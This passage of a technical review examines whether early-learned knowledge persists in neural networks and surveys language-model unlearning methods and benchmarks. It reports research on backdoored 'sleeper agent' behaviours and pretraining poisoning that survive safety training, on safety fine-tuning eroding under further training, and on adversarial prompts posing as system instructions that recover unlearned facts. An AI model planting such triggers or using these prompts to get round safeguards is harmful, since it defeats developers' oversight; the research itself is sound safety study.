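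Ash and Adams did find settings that let warm-started networks match those trained from scratch, but training then took about as long as starting again. The successful networks' final weights correlated little with their starting weights, which suggests that these networks had discarded much of what they learned in the first stage.

In one experiment, the network made 350 passes through the first half of the data and then 350 through the whole set, so it saw the early images twice as often as the late ones. The results therefore can't separate the effect of early learning from that of repetition.

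The damage was also easy to repair. Before each new stage of training, Ash and Adams changed every weight as follows:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple network with three layers, λ = 0.6 multiplies the scores for the possible answers by 0.6³, or about 0.22. If "cat" led "dog" by 5 points, it now leads by about 1.1. The answer stays the same, but the network is less confident, so familiar examples again produce sizeable gradients. Without this step, new examples produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, and learning becomes unbalanced.

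In a test where the network received 1,000 more images at each stage, setting λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch and took much less training. The effect of early learning was therefore not permanent, although removing it this way required keeping the old images for further training.

### Primacy bias

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Many agents store their experiences in a "replay buffer" and train on them repeatedly. The agent can train on early experiences more often than on recent ones because they have been stored longer. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can rely so heavily on early experience that they fail to learn from later experience.

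In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after nearly a million further data points.

Nikishin and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the agent had merely collected poor data. They trained an agent with nine updates per action, and it performed badly. They then gave its stored experiences to a new agent with random weights, which quickly learned to run well. The data were good enough, so the problem was in the first agent's network.

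As a remedy, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the stored experiences, called the replay buffer. This raised the average score on a set of Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated robots, it raised the average scores of two other algorithms from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Emptying the replay buffer as well severely hurt performance, so the recovery depended on relearning from old data.

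The first experiment combined early learning with extreme repetition. It had no agent that trained 100,000 times on 100 data points halfway through its life, so it does not show how much the timing mattered.

### Losing the ability to learn

According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since moved away from attributing primacy bias to excessive training on early data and now look more to measurable changes such as inactive units and growing weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that the bias could be a case of "loss of plasticity", in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new.

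*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can get worse at learning new tasks as they train on thousands of tasks of equal difficulty. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, such as cats and houses. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new images in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a simple linear network.

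In another experiment, a network started with five categories of images and gained five more at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first, the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it started to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

One cause of the loss of ability to learn is that some units stop responding. A common kind of unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0 and its gradient is 0, so gradient descent can't change its incoming weights. Weights also tended to grow, and the remaining units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues maintained the ability to learn by resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each training step.

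Researchers can mistake loss of plasticity for durable knowledge. If a network adapts slowly to everything, it may also be slow to stop giving an old answer, whether it learned that answer early or late. But a network that learns poorly doesn't necessarily remember well. Dohare and colleagues distinguish loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can test for loss of plasticity by measuring how quickly the same network learns something new. If it learns easily, something else explains the slow unlearning.

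### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

The models that Chew and colleagues tested in 2026 pass that check, since they readily learned invented people and landmarks through fine-tuning. One unlearning method then lowered performance on these much faster than on real faces and landmarks. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others ruined the model.

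The real and invented items differ in timing, repetition and entanglement, and also in how the network learned them. Chew and colleagues used LoRA both to teach the invented items and to unlearn, so the invented knowledge came from the same restricted kind of change that the unlearning methods could make. Full fine-tuning might narrow or widen the gap.

Their proof that removing pretrained knowledge must damage other knowledge doesn't depend on age either:

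1. Assume that moving the weights by a distance of 1 lowers the target score by at most K. Lowering it by γ then means moving them by at least γ/K.
2. Assume that moving the weights by a distance d can improve other knowledge by at most ε₀d but also harms it by at least μd²/2.
3. If γ/K is large enough, the harm must exceed the improvement.

With K = μ = γ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights have to move by at least 1, so other scores fall by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The second assumption presupposes entanglement, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it is strong. If it held for something the model learned yesterday, the same calculation would apply, with damage measured against yesterday's model.

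### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse unsafe requests, but a little further training often weakens this behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the model to a spring that tends to return to its pretrained state, and calls this "elasticity". In the experiments, performance on the fine-tuned behaviour fell quickly at first with further training, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

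Their theory treats a language model as a way to compress text, since good predictions allow short encodings. Suppose that a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small fine-tuning dataset, and someone adds a still smaller third one. The theory predicts that

loss of fit to the fine-tuning data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by that of the fine-tuning dataset. With 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of fine-tuning, k is 1,000, so the disturbance affects the fine-tuned behaviour roughly 1,000 times as much.

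This formula does not depend on the order of training. The theory treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, so the larger one would have more influence even if it had come last. Because the argument is about the amount of data, it supports the claim that early learning lasts longer only because pretraining happens to be both first and largest. The theory also leaves out catastrophic forgetting, which can occur because real fine-tuning trains on the new data alone.

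Ji and colleagues also report that more thoroughly fine-tuned models revert faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained in the opposite direction.

A later experiment did not find the predicted return. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining text and then tested how the models behaved after post-training. Tendencies from pretraining survived post-training, as Ji and colleagues would expect. But further training on ordinary multiple-choice questions and programming examples generally did not change the models' level of misaligned behaviour. This training material was harmless, so the result doesn't rule out a return under training that directly opposes the fine-tuned behaviour.

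### Longer pretraining can make knowledge more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model lose more when it is fine-tuned, so more pretraining does not always make knowledge more durable. They took copies of a model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens ended up about 2% worse on several standard tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning.

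Longer pretraining here improves the model but also increases the damage from fine-tuning. Suppose it raises a model's score from 60 to 62 but increases the damage from 3 points to 6. The fine-tuned model then scores 56 instead of 57. Springer and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic overtraining".

The saved copies also differed in the step size that pretraining had reached, which could have affected the result. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the step size to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size also did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens.

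Catastrophic overtraining did not appear in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear only later in larger models, or not at all. Because the experiments measured performance, some of the knowledge that seemed lost may only have been hidden, as in the work by Palit and colleagues. The experiments varied the length of pretraining rather than the age of particular facts, but they show that long training can make a network's abilities easier to disrupt.

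### Planted behaviours

Another way to test persistence is to train a model to show an unusual behaviour only when the input contains a certain trigger, then see whether ordinary safety training removes it. Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024 with what they called "sleeper agents". According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on inputs designed to provoke it. In some cases, the last method taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to notice.

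Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours after pretraining, so their result is evidence that late learning can persist, but it does not support the claim that early learning lasts longer. The behaviours may also have survived safety training only because that training did not include the trigger. If a behaviour never appears during training, gradient descent is unlikely to change the weights that produce it very much.

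In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers instead planted four types of behaviour during pretraining, using 0.1% of the data. Three survived later training as a chatbot, one of them even when planted through only 0.001% of the data. The fourth, compliance with unsafe requests, did not survive, and it is also the behaviour that safety training most directly opposes.

Safety training was more effective in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Fine-tuning had planted the behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and 50 to 100 safe examples were enough to weaken it greatly but not eliminate it. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the behaviour almost disappeared. The experiments measured only the models' outputs, so some of the behaviour may have remained in the weights.

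The type of behaviour, the later training and the size of the model, among other factors, may be why the results differ. None of these three experiments planted the same behaviour equally often in pretraining and in fine-tuning, which would be the relevant comparison for testing whether early learning lasts longer than late learning.

### Early examples fade

The most direct evidence on timing comes from privacy research. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, inserted chosen examples into training at known points and never used them again. They then tracked how easily an attacker could tell that the model had trained on them. Some of the tests used "canaries", artificial examples such as random strings that the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. They measured memory of a canary by its exposure:

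exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real one)

With 1,024 possible canaries, the exposure is 10 if the model assigns the real one the highest probability. It is 1 if the real one ranks 512th, which is about the average rank expected by chance.

In a speech recognition model, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the canaries stopped appearing in the data, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was roughly 2. A language model with 110 million weights forgot its canaries within 10,000 steps, even those it had seen many times.

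Jagielski and colleagues found that repetition had a much clearer effect than timing. In an image classifier, images that had appeared ten times were still easier for attackers to detect after 20,000 steps than images that had appeared once were after 200. Timing alone had no consistent effect. The classifier forgot images from epoch 20 sooner than images from later epochs, but there was little difference between epochs 40 and 80. In the language model, it made little difference whether the canaries appeared 10% or 50% of the way through training.

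Step size affected how long learning lasted in one situation, when the classifier's training cut it to a tenth at epoch 60. The influence of images shown just before the cut lasted much longer than that of images shown just after it, because the smaller steps that followed did less to overwrite it. Images can therefore have a lasting influence without appearing early in training.

These tests can't prove that an example has left no trace. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with a small model by giving an attacker the complete training data and the exact order in which the model saw them. By simulating the training with and without an example from epoch 5, the attacker could still detect it with 97% accuracy 95 epochs later. The final weights still depended on the example, but an attacker without that information could not distinguish its effect from everything else that influenced them.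 For the simpler problem of estimating an average from random samples, they proved that after k further steps this detectable difference is at most proportional to 1/k.

A model may also keep a general pattern after forgetting the individual example. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), image classifiers that continue training on other data forget mislabelled examples quickly and unusual ones slowly, but still classify typical ones correctly. A typical picture of a cat resembles many others with the same label, which reinforce the same answer. This fits the view that knowledge lasts because of its connections to other knowledge, regardless of when the network learned it.

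### Separating timing from repetition and entanglement

Comparing what a network happens to learn first with what it learns later can be misleading, even within a single training run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), a classifier tended to forget images more often the later it first classified them correctly (rank correlation 0.56). But it saw every image throughout training, so the images it learned late were probably harder. The images it forgot most often were often ambiguous, such as a truck against a brown background.

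Experiments that control the order of learning give little support to the claim that early learning lasts longer. Davidson and Mozer found that, apart from the first two tasks, a network forgot a newly learned task more slowly the later it came in the sequence. Yu and colleagues found that models usually unlearned refusals of unsafe requests most slowly when they had learned them last. The language model forgot the canaries at about the same rate whether they appeared early or halfway through training.

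The exception is the blur experiment by Achille and colleagues, in which 40 epochs of blurred images did lasting harm early in training but little or none later. Timing can therefore affect which features a network builds and how well it learns from later data. This could indirectly protect some of a language model's early knowledge if the model builds much of its later knowledge on the same features, but the early knowledge would then last because of entanglement.

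None of these experiments shows that individual facts last longer when learned early, once repetition and entanglement are equal, but they don't rule it out in large language models. The canaries were random strings in a small model, and Jagielski and colleagues measured how they faded during ordinary training, not how hard they were to unlearn deliberately. A direct test would teach a model similar invented facts at several points in pretraining, with equal repetition and equally many related facts, and then measure how much unlearning each one takes.

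## Unlearning methods for language models and their test scores

The effort needed to make a language model unlearn a fact depends on the method and on what counts as forgetting. Researchers have proposed many methods and tests, and a method can score well on a standard test even though the model can still produce the material it was supposed to forget.

### Why forgetting lacks a target

When a developer teaches a model that an author was born in Lisbon, the training text contains the right answer, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. A request to forget the birthplace specifies only an answer to avoid, so the model could move away from "Lisbon" by naming another city, saying that it doesn't know or producing gibberish. A model retrained without the birthplace data would show which response to aim for, but developers of large models rarely have one.

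Language models learn with one standard loss, but Qiu and colleagues found many different losses for unlearning. Some act on the probability of particular texts, some on the whole distribution over possible next tokens, and some on the activity inside the network.

If false documents have taught a model a wrong birthplace, retraining it without them would erase the error and might also bring back the right answer. The test framework *RESTOR* checks for both effects, and some popular unlearning methods achieve only the first.

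### Gradient ascent has no floor

Developers usually combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set, which means minimising

L = −γ · L_forget + α · L_retain

where γ and α set the balance. L_forget is −log p, and p is the probability that the model gives to the forget text. This loss is 0.7 when p is one half, 13.8 when p is one in a million and 27.6 when p is one in a trillion. The total can therefore always fall further if the forget text becomes even less likely, whatever happens to everything else.

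The size of the gradient makes this worse. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score has size 1 − p. This gradient shrinks during learning, as descent raises p, but grows during unlearning by ascent, from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* reports that plain gradient ascent reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 24.7%. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, also fell from 59.8% to 24.7%. Both tests offer four options per question, so the model did no better than guessing on either.

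Part of the problem is that the forget text, such as a passage about viruses, consists mostly of ordinary words, and gradient ascent makes those less likely too. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by targeting only the key tokens.

Adding a retain loss did not save the model in the biology experiment, where its MMLU accuracy was still only 25.1%. The two gradients can cancel each other out. Suppose that the retain loss calls for a step of (1, 0) and the forget loss for a step of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the retain set. A technique called PCGrad first removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient:

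g̃_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Here g_f and g_r are the forget and retain gradients, and the correction applies only when g_f · g_r is negative. In the example, the forget step becomes (0, 1) and the sum becomes (1, 1). The paper's own method, SAGO, makes a similar correction weight by weight. It follows only the retain gradient where the two gradients have opposite signs, and only the forget gradient elsewhere.

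With SAGO, gradient ascent and a retain loss reduced biology accuracy to 26.0% but left MMLU accuracy at 54.1%. Most of the damage to general ability was therefore avoidable and came from how the method combined forgetting with retention.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) gives the forget loss a floor. It compares the answer's current probability, p, with its probability before unlearning, p_ref, and minimises

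L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p_ref))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and β controls how soon the push fades. Writing r for p / p_ref, the loss simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + r^β). It can't go below zero, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes very unlikely.

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, r starts at 1 and the multiplier is 2/2 = 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. Once the answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold, r is 0.01 and the multiplier is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, so almost none of the push remains.

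Because p is the probability of the whole answer, it falls a hundredfold when the probability of each token in a 20-token answer falls by only about a fifth. The multiplier also depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, a value that researchers often use, the multiplier is still 0.77 after a hundredfold fall in p, and NPO remains close to gradient ascent.

SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO. SimNPO needs no reference model, and it divides the log probability by the answer's length so that long answers don't dominate. AltPO penalizes the answer to be forgotten and also rewards a plausible alternative, so the model has a target to learn in its place.

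### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activity and leaves its answers to follow. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and a random direction u in the space of that layer's activity.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
3. When the model reads forget text, push its activity at that layer towards a large fixed vector, c·u.
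4. When it reads retain text, keep its activity close to that of the frozen copy.

The loss is

L_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ that of the frozen copy. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero, and training has a definite point to reach.

However, that point is arbitrary, and a model never trained on virology would not respond to every virology text with the same random pattern. The method also requires the model to detect forget text to misdirect it. This fits the account by Ren and colleagues, in which an unlearned model still detects the forgotten topic and then answers badly.

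### "Who's Harry Potter"

Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft proposed another way to find a target in 2023, and named it after their test case, the Harry Potter books. They made the model more of an expert on the material, to see which answers depend on it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea as follows:

1. Copy the model and train the copy further on the forget set until it overfits.
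2. For each next token, compare the probabilities that the two models give.
3. Lower the probability of every token that the overfitted copy favours more than the original does.
4. Choose the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

In symbols, the adjusted probability is

P_original − α · max(P_overfit − P_original, 0)

For example, when asked to name Harry's best friend, the original model might give "Ron" a probability of 0.50 and "Jack" 0.10, while the overfitted copy gives them 0.75 and 0.04. With α = 2, "Ron" falls to 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0, and "Jack" stays at 0.10. The answer is now one that someone who hadn't read the books might give. The original method then fine-tunes the model towards such generic predictions, whereas Wu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities during generation, leaving the original weights unchanged.

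The formula can change only tokens whose probability rises in the copy. If further training lowers the probability of the right answer, no value of α will remove that answer. Wu and colleagues raised α to 100 million, and the method still left most of the connected facts they wanted to remove.

### What TOFU, WMDP and MUSE measure

Many of the published scores come from three benchmarks. One of them, TOFU ("task of fictitious unlearning"), uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Developers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a reference model on only the remaining ones.

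TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference. For each question, the test uses the ratio of the probabilities of wrong answers to that of a correct one. A forget quality of 0.99 means that the test detected almost no difference between the two models, not that 99% of the information is gone. With two forgotten authors, the test has only 40 questions in which to detect a difference. A second score, model utility, combines results on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

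Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| Learned prompt (SPUL) | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
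| Examples in the prompt (ICUL) | 0.405 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

The last two methods steer the model through its input and leave its weights unchanged. The learned-prompt method's own measure, accuracy on the forget set, barely changed as the number of forgotten authors grew, so the method's collapse appears only in forget quality. Another score in the same comparison tests whether an attacker can recognise the forgotten examples, with zero as the ideal. With two authors forgotten, NPO scored 29.4 on this test, although it nearly matched the reference on another measure. RMU scored −29.9 and SimNPO scored 4.3.

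Researchers still use TOFU to develop unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with higher forget quality than its competitors and much less word overlap between the model's answers and those it was meant to forget. But less overlap isn't always better, since a model never trained on text about an author would still match some common phrases in the answers.

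For the question of early and late learning, TOFU has an important limitation. Its facts come from fine-tuning, and Chew and colleagues found that performance on fine-tuned facts falls much faster under unlearning than performance on pretrained ones. WMDP is more demanding in this respect, because it concerns hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that models pick up in pretraining. It scores accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with 25% as the level of guessing, and researchers usually report MMLU alongside it. These are the results from the paper that introduced SAGO:

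| Method | Biology | MMLU after biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU after cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.8% | 44.4% | 59.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 24.7% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| NPO | 27.1% | 30.8% | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| NPO, retain loss | 30.5% | 38.2% | 31.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO, retain loss, SAGO | 30.0% | 56.0% | 29.6% | 58.5% |
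| RMU | 28.0% | 50.1% | 27.7% | 57.8% |

NPO's floor was not enough to protect general ability in the biology test. RMU preserved much more of it, but MMLU accuracy still fell by almost 10 points. Doshi and Stickland also found that unlearning on WMDP notably reduced general ability, generally more with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, than with RMU.

WMDP has no retrained reference model for comparison, so a score near 25% shows only that the model no longer picks the right answers more often than chance. A broken model would pass that part of the test as easily as one that had lost exactly the intended knowledge.

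MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and books, using six criteria. Three check whether the model can still recite the text it was meant to forget, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three check whether the model remains useful in general, and whether the unlearning method can handle larger forget sets and repeated requests. The last two matter in practice because removal requests keep arriving, and small losses from each one add up.

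Jiang, Zhai and colleagues point out that researchers often write the questions for such benchmarks from the forget text in an ad hoc way, which leaves unpredictable gaps in what the questions cover. The forget and retain sets may also contain the same knowledge, which makes it unclear whether the model should forget that knowledge.

All these methods need little computation. If each of the 400 question-and-answer pairs for 20 TOFU authors has about 100 tokens, ten passes through them come to 400,000 tokens, about a ten-millionth of a 4-trillion-token pretraining run. A retain set roughly doubles the work, and methods that use a frozen copy of the model must also run it. If passing these tests counted as removal, removing the facts would take no more training than adding them, and the claim that removal is harder would be false as far as computation goes.

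### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can lose a fact and keep everything needed to work it out. Wu and colleagues give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a model forgets this but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who asks for those two facts can infer the third. (The example follows a rule in the benchmark that treats a husband's children as his wife's.)

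They call a fact deeply unlearned if no chain of rules leads to it from the facts that remain. To block every chain, a developer must remove at least one link from each, and there may be several ways to do so. A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal blocks all the chains, with none to spare. Wu and colleagues scored each method in two ways:

recall = |U ∩ M| / |M|

accuracy = share of the facts outside M that the model still knows

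where U is the set of facts that the model has lost and M is the minimal set that U covers best. If M has five facts and the model has lost four of them, recall is 0.8. Any recall below 1 means that at least one chain still leads to the target.

To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, each in a separate run. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, "Who's Harry Potter" and a "task vector" method, which overfits a copy of the model to the target and moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

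Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage. But for deep unlearning, no method reached an average of 0.8 on both scores on any model. With a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Forgetting a single relationship therefore removed almost a quarter of the unrelated facts, about 160 of 700. Blocking every chain can require removing more than ten facts, which partly explains the damage. The larger models generally did better, perhaps because they represent the connections between facts more accurately.

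Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than exact unlearning. A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would still fail the deep unlearning test, because it would know about her husband and Wyatt's father and the deleted fact can be inferred from those. These results therefore don't show that unlearning failed by the usual definition. Deep unlearning is the right standard for keeping a secret, but it is too strict if the goal is only to remove the influence of one document.

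### Reworded questions

Standard tests ask their questions plainly, but users may not. Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, took the models that had forgotten two TOFU authors with NPO, SimNPO, AltPO or RMU. They then asked each of them the 40 questions about those authors in eight adversarial styles, which made 1,280 responses in all. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed. A third judged how much of the right answer each response revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. They also presented the results on Microsoft Research's blog on 30 November 2026, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

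| Model | Forget quality | Recovery rate under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

These rates measure how often prompts recovered the unlearned information without further training of the model. Rewording was the least effective of the four categories of prompt, averaging about 70%, and its multiple-choice versions had the lowest rates, between 45% and 70%. Prompts that claimed special authority or posed as system instructions succeeded about 87% of the time. Role-play and text-completion prompts each succeeded about 80% of the time.

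Fairly direct questions also succeeded about 80% of the time, so clever wording can't fully explain the gap between the two columns. Forget quality depends on the probabilities of prepared answers, not on what the model writes when asked a question, so the two scores would probably conflict somewhat even without an attack.

The recovery rates are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had accepted false answers, including one that named the wrong professions for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. The judge's scores closely tracked word overlap with the right answer (a correlation of 0.924), but this is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, since a false answer in the same sentence pattern also overlaps with the right one.

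A more serious gap is the lack of a rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Some answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovery is that the author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 72.8% reflects surviving knowledge. At least some of it does, because the AltPO model correctly stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and the NPO model repeated a long sentence about the other author's parents word for word.

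Translating the questions had much less effect. Across seven languages, 33 of 1,116 responses, about 3%, overlapped enough with the right answer to count as a leak. The questions were plain and leaks were measured differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In German the rate was exactly 10% for all four methods, which may mean that a few questions were easy to answer from the names alone.

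### Why some material is harder to unlearn

One explanation is entanglement: the network represents the material to forget and the material to keep in similar ways, so changing one changes the other. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured this in image classifiers as

entanglement = (V_retain + V_forget) / (½(D_retain + D_forget))

Here V is how widely a set's representations spread around their own average, and D is the squared distance of that average from the average of all the data. For example, if each representation is a single number, with the forget set at 1 and 3 and the retain set at 7 and 9, entanglement is 2/9, or about 0.2. If the forget set is at 4 and 6 and the retain set at 5 and 7, entanglement is 2/0.25, or 8.

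The unlearning score measured how closely the result matched a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images. For example, differences of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points give a score of 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. Every method scored lower when entanglement was high. Scores dropped the most for methods that train the network to give wrong labels to the forget set, probably because the network also learned to mislabel similar images in the retain set.

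Language models show a similar pattern. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, unlearning a family relationship damaged knowledge of other relationships more than knowledge of birthplaces and jobs. SAGO protected MMLU scores well but protected closely related facts much less. On RWKU, a benchmark that tests such facts, SAGO's best average score was 56.9, compared with 85.1 before unlearning.

A second explanation looks at the circuits that produce an answer. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* compares each example's circuit with those of examples already known to be easy or hard to unlearn:

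difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

where s_easy and s_hard measure how similar the circuits are. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, difficulty is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Easy examples tended to use short pathways in the earlier and middle parts of the network, and hard ones longer pathways closer to the output. For NPO on TOFU, choosing a hard forget set reduced the unlearning score from 54.0 to 35.7.

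This score is more useful for predicting difficulty than for explaining it, since the researchers found the reference examples by trying to unlearn them. It is still relevant to the age claim, because the model learned all the TOFU facts in the same fine-tuning, so facts of the same age can differ greatly in difficulty.

Difficulty may also depend on the method. Gupta and colleagues found only weak correlations, between −0.02 and 0.29, between how much questions leaked after one method and how much they leaked after another. Noise in the judge's scores would also lower these correlations, so part of the difficulty could still be common to all the methods.

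Two papers report seemingly contradictory findings on memorisation, but they define both memorisation and forgetting differently. Zhao and colleagues found that heavily memorised examples were harder for most methods to unlearn. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, found that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier.

Zhao and colleagues define an example's memorisation as the probability that a network predicts its given label after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. A mislabelled photograph might score 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and a typical picture of a cat 1.0 − 0.98 = 0.02. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model resembles one retrained without the example. The network's answer for the mislabelled photograph has to change a great deal, while its answer for the cat can stay the same because a retrained network would recognise the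 cat anyway.

Chang and Khanna compare how easily whole models forget. By their definition, a model memorises when it fits noise peculiar to each example instead of a pattern that the examples share. They count forgetting as easy if the loss on the forget set rises quickly, and they don't compare the result with a retrained model. They trained an image classifier on photographs with different amounts of added noise, then combined gradient ascent on a tenth of the images (the forget set) with descent on the rest (the retain set). After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most, though individual runs varied widely. In their theory, when examples share a pattern, training on the retain set keeps restoring what ascent removes from the forget set, but it doesn't restore the fit to noise peculiar to one example.

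The results are therefore compatible. The network's output on a memorised example must change more to match a retrained network's, but it is also easier to change. Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this, since several methods left accuracy on the least memorised images very high, while accuracy on the most memorised ones could fall substantially. Memorised examples are difficult to unlearn partly because it is hard to stop at the right point, and a fast-rising loss does not make that easier.

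Zhao and colleagues turned this into a method. They divided a forget set of 3,000 images into three groups by how strongly the model had memorised them, then unlearned the groups one after another. On one image dataset, the best combination left the least memorised group alone, trained the model further on the retained images to unlearn the middle group, and used wrong labels for the most memorised group. This combination scored 0.965 out of 1, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole forget set at once.

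## Retraining tests and internal measurements of unlearned models

Even many failed attempts to recover knowledge from an unlearned model don't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a single later success would prove that the model still held it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained a language model that had undergone RMU, the method that pushes internal activity towards a random pattern. The model then readily answered multiple-choice questions on the forgotten subject, but it still couldn't complete sentences about it well. A researcher who had tried only sentence completion could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

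### Facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger define removal by mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Take their question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the right answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

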